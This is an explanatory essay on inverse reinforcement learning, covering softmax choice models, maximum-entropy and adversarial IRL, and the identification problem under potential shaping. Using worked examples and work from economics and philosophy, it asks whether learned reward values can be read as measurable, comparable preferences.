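# Reading learned reward values as quantified preferences and using them to classify decision-makers

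## How a reward function is learned from observed choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for each thing an agent might do, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL instead starts with a record of what a person, an animal or a program did, and searches for rewards that would explain the behaviour as an attempt to collect them. Engineers use IRL because demonstrating a task is often easier than writing down what counts as doing it well. Economists have long used very similar methods to measure what people want.

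Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, divided the day of each respondent to a Singapore travel survey into 96 quarter-hours and trained a neural network to assign a reward to each one. Adding the 96 rewards gives a total for the day. Extending the economists' use, one could compare these totals to say that one day was better than another for the person who lived it, or that one person gets more out of her days than her neighbour does. Whether such statements mean anything depends on what the rewards represent, which in turn depends on how the network arrives at them.

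### The decision problem

IRL describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made over time. For example, an office worker is at her desk at 17:00 in a building that closes at 17:30. Every 15 minutes, she either stays or leaves.

A *state* s is everything about her situation that affects the choice and its consequences. Here it is the time and the fact that she is still at her desk. An *action* a is what she does next, and the *transition* p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Staying at 17:00 always leads to being at her desk at 17:15, and leaving ends the problem. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything from the past that still matters. If she leaves early after bad nights, the state must include how she slept last night. Her *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s.

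The *reward* r(s,a) is the number assigned to taking action a in state s. Suppose she is tired at 17:00, so staying has a reward of −1, and can finish a report at 17:15, so staying then has a reward of 2. Leaving has a reward of 0 at either time. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards; here it is 0.9. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along a sequence of actions, so staying until the building closes has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, while leaving at once has a return of 0. The *value* V(s) is the return she can expect from state s onward.

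### The softmax rule

An agent who simply maximised return would stay until 17:30 every day. People in the same observable situation do different things on different days, and a model that gives those other actions a probability of zero cannot fit the record at all. Most current IRL therefore uses the softmax choice rule:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The sum runs over every action a′ available in the state. Q(s,a) is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The noise scale σ sets how random the choices are for given differences in Q. The probability of choosing the action with the highest Q approaches 1 as σ shrinks towards zero, and all actions become close to equally likely as σ grows.

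Q in turn comes from the soft Bellman equation, which ties the worth of acting now to the value of the next state:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

The first sum is over possible next states and the second is over actions. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum. It is always a little higher than the largest single Q, and the difference is what the noise adds.

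We can solve the office worker's example by hand, working backwards with σ = 1. At 17:15 nothing follows, so the two Q values equal the rewards, 2 and 0, and the value of being at her desk is log(e² + 1) = 2.13. At 17:00 the Q value of staying is −1 + 0.9 × 2.13, or 0.91.

| Time and action | Reward r | Q | Probability | Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00, stay | −1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| 17:00, leave | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | −1.25 |
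| 17:15, stay | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 17:15, leave | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −2.13 |

At 17:00 she stays on 71 per cent of days, although staying has the lower immediate reward of the two actions. Her choices track Q, which combines an action's immediate reward with the later rewards it makes possible. Ranking the two actions' immediate rewards by how often she chooses each would therefore put them in the wrong order.

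The last column is the *advantage*, which is an action's Q minus the state's value. In the softmax model it equals σ log π(a|s), the noise scale times the log-probability of the action. The advantage is never positive because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a negative number in that column does not mean the decision-maker dislikes the action.

### What the noise stands for

Economists interpret σ as a measure of tastes that the observer cannot see. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this tradition, which goes back to Daniel McFadden's models of single choices and Rust's models of repeated choices. Each time the worker chooses, every action carries a private shock, a bonus or penalty that she knows about and the researcher doesn't. She picks the action with the highest sum of Q and shock, so nothing about her choice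 is random to her. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, her choices look to the researcher exactly like the softmax rule. The average shock behind a chosen action is then −σ log π(a|s). On the rare days when the worker leaves at 17:15, the model therefore implies that she had a private reason worth 2.13 on average, just enough to make up for the report she didn't finish.

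In machine learning, the same σ usually represents a preference for randomness. The agent maximises return plus σ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. Rawat and Rust doubt that this makes sense for people, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They point to an alternative interpretation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about one's options, but it covers only a single choice, not a sequence. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) interprets the entropy bonus more modestly, as a way to let the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

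No amount of choice data can show whether the noise in a worker's choices is taste or error. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the model with private shocks and the model with an entropy bonus have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour, provided the shocks average zero and the two noise scales agree. If the noise is taste, the value of 2.13 at 17:15 includes satisfaction the worker gets from acting on her private reasons, but if it is error, part of that value corresponds to nothing she enjoys.

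### Fitting rewards by matching counts

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL, a method for inferring rewards from observed behaviour. The researcher chooses *features*, measurable properties of a step such as minutes of travel or being at work, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and uses the observed behaviour to find the weights.

The model is fitted to produce the same feature totals, on average, as the observed agent. Gleave and Toyer explain that if the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, an imitator with the same expected totals earns the same expected return, whatever the true weights are. Many policies can match the totals, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the data require. Solving this constrained problem gives each feature a multiplier, which acts as a penalty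 for missing its total, and these multipliers are the reward weights. The resulting policy is again the softmax rule.

(The entropy has to be *causal*, counting only the randomness of actions given what the agent knows at the time. An earlier version used the entropy of whole trajectories, which also counts luck in the transitions and so favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Where each action has a certain result, as in the office, the two agree.)

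The computer alternates between solving the soft Bellman equation for the current weights and correcting the weights. Suppose the worker stays at 17:00 on 71 of 100 recorded days and at 17:15 on 63, and each kind of staying is a feature with its own weight. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 65 and 33, which are too low, so both weights rise. But as the weight on 17:15 nears 2, the prospect of finishing the report also raises the predicted count at 17:00, which would reach 87 if the first weight were still zero. That is too high, so the corrections lower the first weight until it settles at −1, a negative reward for something she does on most days.

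This was possible because the features included no separate reward for leaving. Without that assumption, other rewards fit the same 100 days equally well.

Econometricians had developed an equivalent method separately. Their *dynamic discrete choice* models start from private shocks and choose the reward parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The classic example is Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes maximizing this likelihood, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint, as a standard approach. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that when rewards are linear in features, Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL follow the same gradient, which makes them the same estimator.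 For each feature, the gradient is the observed total minus the predicted total, so it is zero exactly when the totals match. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum-entropy form to very large populations in which each agent responds to the crowd.

The match gives IRL a respectable economic interpretation, in which rewards can be read as utilities. This interpretation depends on the economists' assumptions that the state includes everything relevant to the choice, that shocks are independent from one step to the next, and that the researcher has correctly specified the decision-maker's beliefs about the future.

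### Adversarial IRL

The count-matching procedure must solve the whole decision problem again at every correction. Its classic form also needs a list of all states and known transition probabilities. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) avoids both requirements by training two models against each other. This method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), produced the Singapore rewards.

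One model is an imitator, a policy π that produces artificial behaviour. The other is a discriminator D, a classifier that estimates whether a given step comes from the real record or from the imitator. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The imitator generates a batch of action sequences.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of real and generated steps, learning to label them correctly.
3. The discriminator's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), become the reward signal for the imitator.
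4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the imitator to collect more of that signal, which makes its behaviour harder to tell from the real thing.

What makes this a method for learning rewards, and not only for copying, is the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here f is a score that a neural network computes for each step. An action may be common among the generated steps merely because the imitator currently gives it a high probability, so the classifier corrects for this by comparing exp(f) with π(a|s), the imitator's probability of taking that action. The log-odds in step 3 then simplify to f − log π(a|s). Their average sum over a sequence equals the average total of f plus an entropy bonus, so the imitator is solving the problem with σ = 1 and f as the reward.

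If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so D is one half for every step and exp(f) must equal the real agent's probability of the action. Then f = log π(a|s), which is the advantage. For the office worker, f would be −0.34 for staying at 17:00 and −1.25 for leaving, as shown in the last column of the table.

An advantage is not yet a reward, as Kang stresses, because it does not separate what is attractive about the action itself from what is attractive about where it leads. Fu and colleagues therefore built f from two networks:

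f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward term g is meant to represent the immediate reward. The shaping term h assigns a number to each state, ideally the state's value. The discounted number for the next state minus the number for the current state is added to g. For staying at 17:00, the intended split is −1 + 1.91 − 1.25 = −0.34, where −1 is the true reward, represented by g, and the rest comes from h. The discriminator's task does not require this split, and g recovers the true reward only under restrictive conditions, including that the reward does not depend on the action.

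The phrase "the reward" is therefore ambiguous in work that uses AIRL. Liang and colleagues call the whole expression, f here, the "reward function" and g the "immediate reward approximator". Rawat and Rust take g as the reward to extract after training. In the algorithm of Fu and colleagues, the word also refers to the imitator's signal, f − log π(a|s), which is zero everywhere once training has fully succeeded. These quantities can differ in how they order actions as well as in scale. At 17:00, f is higher for staying than for leaving, although the true reward for staying is lower.

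### Predicting behaviour and recovering preferences

A model can reproduce behaviour well without containing a usable reward. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with generative adversarial imitation learning, a similar method whose discriminator has no special form and yields no reward function. They judged the difference in performance negligible on four simulated control tasks, including a swinging pendulum and a running four-legged "ant". Successful imitation is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what the agent was trying to achieve.

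The office example shows why. If the advantages in the last column are used as rewards in the soft Bellman equation, the worker's predicted behaviour is exactly the same as before. She stays at 17:00 on 71 per cent of days, and on 88 per cent of those days she stays again at 17:15. Past data therefore can't distinguish the advantages from the true rewards. But if the building closes at 17:15, so that she can no longer finish the report, the model with the true rewards predicts that she stays at 17:00 on 27 per cent of days. With the advantages, it still predicts 71 per cent, because the advantage of staying at 17:00 already includes the appeal of finishing the report.

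For many purposes this doesn't matter. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL system for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A route planner can be that useful without anyone knowing whether a trip was worth more to one driver than to another. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel-behaviour models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) say that claims about preference need different evidence from claims about prediction. Researchers can test prediction for the same population and network on trips held back from training. To test whether a model has recovered utilities or rewards, they need either an intervention that changes the agents' circumstances or data from simulated agents whose rewards they set themselves.

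## What a number must do to measure a preference

IRL fits reward values that make a record of behaviour probable. Whether these values also measure preferences depends on what they represent in the person, and on which relations between the numbers, such as their order or ratios, also hold between the things they represent.

### Choice, satisfaction and welfare

A person has a *preference* for one alternative over another if she ranks it higher, all things considered. A *utility* is a number that represents something like a preference, but researchers have used the word for at least two different things. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) defines *decision utility*, or choice utility, as the weight an outcome carries in a decision. *Experienced utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility". People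 can report experienced utility moment by moment or from memory, but the reports from memory contain systematic errors.

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person living it. On many accounts it includes things such as health, even if the person neither enjoys nor chooses them. *Reward* in IRL is by definition none of these, but it is closest to choice utility because the model fits rewards to choices.

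A smoker has been trying to quit for ten years but still lights a cigarette at every break. Her choices give smoking a high choice utility, though the cigarette may give her little pleasure beyond relieving a craving, and it damages her health. A model fitted to what she does on her breaks will assign smoking a high reward, which is correct if the purpose is to predict what she will do on the next one.

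A commuter in a village with a single morning bus takes it every working day. The softmax rule gives the only available action a probability of 1 whatever its reward, so her record carries no information about whether she likes the bus. The record becomes misleading if the researcher lists a train among her options without knowing that the line has closed. To predict the bus on 99 days out of 100, the model must set its reward 4.6 noise scales above the train's. That gap looks like a strong preference for the bus, but it results from the line being closed.

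A father gets up at three in the morning to sit with a sick child. Staying in bed would be more pleasant and probably better for him, but given everything he cares about, he prefers to get up. His choice expresses what he values. The smoker's choice arguably doesn't, and the commuter had no alternatives to choose between, yet all three actions could have the same high number.

### What each kind of scale allows

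Inches and centimetres are equally good ways to record length. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. He therefore classified scales by the changes they allow. The table uses examples from a later version of his classification, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

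| Scale | Allowed changes | Example | Meaningful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | A ranks above B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | Also: A exceeds B by twice as much as C exceeds D |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, kelvins | Also: A is twice B |

A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.

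Adding up rewards requires more than a ranking. Suppose a researcher knows only how a person ranks three ways to spend a quarter-hour, and labels them 1, 2 and 4 from worst to best. One quarter-hour of the worst and one of the best total 5, which is more than the 4 for two quarter-hours of the middle option. The labels 1, 3 and 4 record the same ranking, but now the two middle quarter-hours have the higher total, 6 instead of 5.

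An interval scale is enough to compare the total rewards of sequences of equal length, because adding a constant to every step changes both totals by the same amount. When the lengths differ, the constant changes the longer sequence's total by more, which can reverse the order of the totals unless the zero point is fixed.

### Utilities from gambles

Ranking outcomes gives only an ordinal scale. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that ranking gambles can give an interval scale.

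Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking in the rain. We assign the train a utility of 1 and walking a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between the bus for certain and a lottery that gives her the train with probability p and the walk otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the bus has a utility of 0.7. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) constructs a whole utility function this way. Any two numbers could replace the 0 and the 1, as long as the train's is higher.

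The method works if her preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: her comparisons never run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which she prefers.

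The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that these conditions hold exactly when some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. That function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, which makes it an interval scale.

Differences in utility then correspond to choices she could make. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain that the utility of A exceeds that of B by as much as the utility of C exceeds that of D exactly when she is indifferent between two coin tosses, one for A or D and the other for B or C. The claim that A has twice as much utility as B can't be translated into choices in this way. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, observe that most economists would not consider such a statement meaningful.

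Ordinary goals can violate independence. Suppose a commuter wants the cheapest option that keeps her chance of being late to 10 per cent or less. She prefers a €5 train that is never late to a free bus that is late a fifth of the time. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she travels or works from home, where she can't be late. Planning to take the bus if she travels now carries an overall risk of 10 per cent, which she accepts, so her preference reverses. No expected utility represents her goal. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with a constraint of this kind can also violate continuity.

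The records used in IRL seldom contain gambles with known odds, so IRL infers the office worker's utility differences from the noise in her choices. The softmax rule converts how often she stays into a gap in utility, which need not match the gap that gambles would reveal. If a careful person picks a slightly better option almost every time, the rule will assign a large gap relative to her small noise scale.

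When each action has only one possible result, a record of an agent's behaviour may contain no information about her attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate an agent's reward from a utility function that she applies to her total reward. They prove that the utility function does not affect which behaviour is optimal when the environment involves no chance. Watching a perfect maximiser in such an environment therefore reveals at most how she ranks the totals.

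### When preferences over sequences add up

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns one utility to each outcome. When an outcome is a whole day, the theorem does not divide that utility among the day's 96 quarter-hours.

Utility can always be split trivially into rewards for each step, as Bowling and colleagues point out, by defining each reward as the change in utility at that step. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier in the day. IRL rewards normally depend only on the current state and action, and a person's preferences must meet further conditions for such rewards to represent them.

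Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a condition they call *memorylessness*, which requires that how a person ranks the possible futures from a state not depend on how she got there. With this condition, each step has two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier can exceed 1, so the result is not yet the discounted sum that IRL uses.

Bowling and colleagues use a condition that fixes the form of the discounting as well. Write t·A for step t followed by the sequence A. In terms of utilities, the condition is:

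u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same step to the start of two sequences must multiply the difference in their values by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. In the office example, γ is 0.9, and finishing the report immediately is worth 2 more than leaving immediately. If the same quarter-hour is added before both, finishing should be worth 1.8 more than leaving, whatever happens in that quarter-hour.

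Together with the four earlier conditions, this one holds exactly when the utility of a sequence has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is the rest of the sequence and an empty sequence has a utility of 0. The standard discounted return also needs γ(t) to be the same for every step. If one quarter-hour is so exhausting that everything after it matters less to the worker, the theorem can give that step a smaller factor, but the standard return can't. A factor of 1 throughout gives a plain sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive the plain sum from a condition they call *additivity*, which implies that a person can improve one part of a sequence without considering the parts already settled.

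In this theorem, the rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor, so they form a ratio scale. The zero comes from comparisons with the empty sequence, which has no steps. Choices between days of equal length include no such comparison, so they cannot determine the zero.

A sum of this kind cannot represent some simple preferences. Suppose someone who likes variety is choosing lunches for two days. She prefers soup then salad to soup twice, and salad then soup to salad twice. The first lunch is the same within each comparison, so the sums can differ only in the reward for the second. The first preference requires salad to have the higher reward on day two, but the second requires soup to have it, so no choice of rewards and discount factors fits both.

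This example is an everyday version of a counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A reward function can represent the preference if the state includes yesterday's lunch, but the researcher has to know that yesterday's lunch matters.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Lazzati and Metelli imagine a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people who have already earned €1,000 to gamble and most people who have earned nothing to take the €50. If the state does not include past earnings, no rewards for the current step can produce both choices.

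Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn users of IRL that a reward function may not adequately capture an agent's preferences unless those preferences meet the conditions. An IRL algorithm will return rewards even when the preferences don't meet them. If the lover of variety starts with soup half the time, she also ends with soup half the time. A model whose state leaves out her first lunch will give soup and salad equal rewards on day two and predict that she picks at random, although her choice is entirely predictable from that first lunch.

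Adding up satisfaction needs its own justification. Kahneman and colleagues propose a theory in which the total experienced utility of an episode depends on the utility of its moments. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems for two of its axioms, separability and time neutrality. Separability means that each stretch of experience contributes to the total independently of the others. *Back to Kahneman* sets a similar requirement and argues that stretches of life that meet it may be hard to find.

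Time neutrality gives every moment the same weight, whereas the return in IRL usually discounts later steps. So even if each inferred reward exactly matched a person's satisfaction at that moment, her discounted return would not equal her total satisfaction.

### A summary of choices or a state of mind

Even when a person's choices meet all of these conditions, economists and philosophers disagree about what her utility function describes. According to *revealed preference theory*, which grew out of the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 work, preferring a to b just means that she chooses a over b, or would if she faced the choice. According to *mentalism*, a preference is a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes her choices.

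Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the two standard objections to revealed preference. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream, anyone who infers that she prefers wasabi will predict her next meal badly. The second is that if preferring the vegetarian dish means nothing more than choosing it, the preference can't explain what caused someone to choose it.

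Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of the first objection. Economists must describe the options in a way that reflects the agent's beliefs, so they should say, for example, that Sam chose what she took to be avocado. But the preference itself can still be a matter of what the agent chooses. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) answers the second objection by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. On a unificationist view, a theory can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern.

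In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma argues that a decision theory that leaves open what causes choices can cover choices with many kinds of causes. She notes that people act from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or long deliberation, and that decision theory has also fitted the behaviour of rats and pigeons.

Thoma also doubts that people have the mental states mentalism requires. For example, someone might drink coffee most mornings but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To represent her choices as consistent, the theorist must distinguish options as specific as "tea on the morning of an important meeting". Thoma thinks people mostly have broader attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee or wanting to stay calm.

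On the mentalist side, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that accounts for everything the person considers relevant. On this view, the father at three in the morning prefers to get up, because duty counts in his ranking along with sleep.

Dietrich and List argue from scientific practice. Physicists accept electrons because their best theories require them, and the best theories of choice require states that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Even if choices were the only evidence, the theories could still be about more than choices. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small apple when offered only the small and medium ones. She may be following a norm of politeness, or she may want the host's approval. Both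 explanations fit her choices so far, but asking her or watching her in a new situation could help settle which is right.

Beck adds that mentalism can also leave open what causes a person's choices. If a preference is whatever plays a certain role in producing choices, habit can play that role in one person and deliberation in another. This weakens Thoma's argument from generality, since her account is not the only one that covers both habit and deliberation.

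Revealed preference is often enough for forecasting, but it does not show that a day with a higher total was better for the person who lived it, because choices contain no information about who benefits. Mentalism does not show this either, since the father's evaluation includes his child's interests as well as his own.

A revealed-preference theorist would treat a number inside a network, such as the reward of −1 for staying at 17:00, as part of a summary of the choices the worker makes or would make. On this view, two networks that predict the same choices in every circumstance, including an earlier closing time, describe the same preferences, however much their numbers differ.

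A mentalist would treat the −1 as a hypothesis that something in the worker, such as tiredness, weighs against staying to that degree. Dietrich and List cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker's distinction between models that match only behaviour and models whose inner processes also match reality. Adversarial IRL trains a network to match behaviour, so a mentalist would want further evidence before accepting the number.

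On either view, the −1 is not the network's own preference. The reward term scores steps that someone else took, and once training ends, the imitator acts without using that term.

### Three claims about comparison

When researchers treat rewards as amounts of preference, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own support.

To claim that the quarter-hour at 17:15 was worth more to the worker than the one at 17:00, a researcher needs data and assumptions that determine how the worker's utility is divided among the steps. If moving a unit of reward from one step to another left every predicted choice the same, the comparison would depend on an arbitrary decision by the researcher or the algorithm.

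Some claims compare whole sequences, such as the claim that, by her own preferences, Tuesday went better than Monday. Such a claim can be true even when the division of reward among steps is arbitrary, because moving a unit between two steps of the same day leaves the undiscounted total unchanged. It can also lack support even when the ranking of steps is secure, as in the earlier example with the labels 1, 2 and 4.

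**Across individuals.** Two utility functions, each with its own unit and zero, can't support the claim that the worker got more out of Tuesday than her colleague did, however well each function fits. The economists Lionel Robbins and John Harsanyi disagreed about whether any evidence could. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable when they share a unit, for instance when an extra euro always adds the same amount to each person's utility. The worker's gain from a shorter commute could then exceed her colleague's by a definite number of euros. But each person's utility still contains an arbitrary constant, so a shared unit does not show whose day was better overall. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the numbers reflect what either person feels.

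## Reward functions that explain the same choices

Very different reward functions can produce the same choice probabilities, so recording more of a person's choices cannot settle how her utility divides among the steps of her day. A theorem describes exactly how those reward functions can differ.

### What choice probabilities determine

Take two actions in the same state and divide one softmax probability by the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

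σ log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

A researcher can estimate the left-hand side by counting. The office worker stays on 88 per cent of the days when she is still at her desk at 17:15, so with σ = 1 the Q of staying is 2 higher than the Q of leaving. If both Q values were 100 higher, she would behave the same way. A researcher can therefore infer from her choices only the differences in Q between the actions available in a state, not the level of Q there.

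Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns that remain when rewards are inferred from a policy. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

### The identification theorem

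Suppose that the researcher knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise scale, and that every action has a positive probability. Two reward functions r and r′ then give the same softmax policy exactly when some function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, satisfies

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here E is the average over the possible next states. A change of this form is called *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential. It raises the reward for entering a state by that state's discounted potential and lowers the reward for any next action by the same amount after discounting, so the two changes cancel. If the process ends, Φ must be zero at the end, because no later step can cancel it.

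The proof needs only the equations for Q and V. Start with rewards r and values V, and try V − Φ as the values under r′. The new Q is then r′ + γ E[V − Φ], which simplifies to Q − Φ. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. The smoothed maximum of the new Q values is V − Φ, as the soft Bellman equation requires. (Cao and colleagues also show that this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1.)

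The other direction uses the fact that σ log π equals the advantage, Q − V, which is r + γ E[V] − V. If r′ gives the same policy, then r′ + γ E[V′] − V′ also equals σ log π. Subtracting the two expressions gives the formula above, with Φ = V − V′. So the n missing numbers are the values of the states. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state a version for problems with a fixed number of steps, where γ can equal 1.

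Economists and computer scientists reached this result separately. In econometrics, Rawat and Rust credit Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). In machine learning, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Cao and colleagues add that, for a softmax agent in a given environment, no other change to the rewards preserves the policy.

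We can infer less about reward values from the choices of a perfect maximiser than from those of a softmax agent. If the office worker stayed until 17:30 every day, she might value finishing the report at 2 or at 200.

### Work or the park

Every Saturday a woman goes either to work or to the park, and then goes home. Let γ and σ both be 1. Work has a reward of 2, the park has a reward of 1, and going home has a reward of 0 from either place. She therefore chooses work with probability e² / (e² + e), or 0.731.

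Shaping with Φ = −3 after work, Φ = 4 after the park, and Φ = 0 in the morning and at home changes the rewards. Going to work now has a reward of 2 − 3 = −1, and going home from work has a reward of 0 + 3 = 3. Going to the park has a reward of 1 + 4 = 5, and going home from there has a reward of 0 − 4 = −4. In the morning, the Q of work is still 2 and the Q of the park is still 1.

| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Log-policy rewards |
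|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 | −1 | −0.31 |
| Home from work | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Park | 1 | 5 | −1.31 |
| Home from the park | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Probability of work | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Read as preferences, the original rewards describe a woman who likes work a little more than the park and doesn't mind the journey home. The shaped rewards describe a woman who dislikes work, loves the park, is relieved to leave the office and hates to leave the park. Shaping reverses which of the two morning steps has the higher reward but leaves the total for each day unchanged, so we could not tell the two women apart even with data from a thousand Saturdays.

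### The log of the policy as a reward function

Setting Φ equal to V gives the last column of the table. Every state then has a value of zero, and the reward for each action is σ log π(a|s), the log-probability of the action times the noise scale. The advantages that reproduced the office worker's behaviour earlier were rewards of this kind.

Such a reward function exists for every policy that gives each action a positive probability, whatever produced the behaviour. A man who decides whether to work each Saturday by tossing a weighted coin, working if it lands heads, has the same last column as the woman if the probability of heads is 73.1 per cent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model's reward remains well defined even when the agent did not choose in the way the model assumes, but that it need not be the agent's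 own. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the rewards measure the agent's preferences, or even that the agent has preferences.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result about algorithms. When a standard form of IRL searches over the log-policy rewards of a class of policies, it solves the same problem as plain imitation, which picks the policy in that class that makes the recorded actions most probable. This equivalence holds for finite data as well as in the limit, so the rewards that IRL returns contain no information beyond what is already in the imitated policy.

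*Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also proves that, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, all the equivalent reward functions give the same difference in value between any two policies. In the example, always working is better than always going to the park by 1 in every column of the table. A researcher who only needs to compare policies in this way can use the log-policy rewards and ignore the rest.

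### What adversarial IRL's score converges to

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) also recovers the log of the policy. Once the imitator matches the agent, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so the full score f equals log π(a|s), the log-policy reward with σ = 1. This result assumes unlimited data, networks flexible enough to represent the solution, and fully converged training.

Any information about immediate rewards must therefore come from the way AIRL splits f into a reward term g and a shaping term h. Where each action has one certain result, rearranging the split gives

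g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s)

This is the formula from the proof, with h in place of the value function. For every h there is a g that produces the same f. If h is 2.31 in the morning and 0 afterwards, g equals the original rewards in the table. If h is 2.31 in the morning, 3 after work and −4 after the park, g equals the shaped rewards. If h is zero everywhere, g equals the log-policy rewards. The discriminator classifies equally well in all three cases. Unless the researcher restricts g or h, the solution that training reaches depends on incidental features such as the networks' starting weights.

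### Predictions when circumstances change

Equivalent reward functions still predict the same choices after the same amounts are added to each. If the park begins to serve a free lunch worth 0.5, the researcher adds 0.5 to the park's reward in each column, and the predicted probability of work falls to 0.622 in every column. The predictions also still match after an action is removed, provided the remaining actions lead where they did before.

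The original and shaped rewards predict different choices when the actions' outcomes change, because the potentials cancel only under the old dynamics. Suppose the buses stop running, so the woman sleeps wherever she spent the day and the problem ends after her first step. The original rewards still predict that she works with probability 0.731. The shaped rewards, −1 for work and 5 for the park, predict that she works with probability of about 0.0025.

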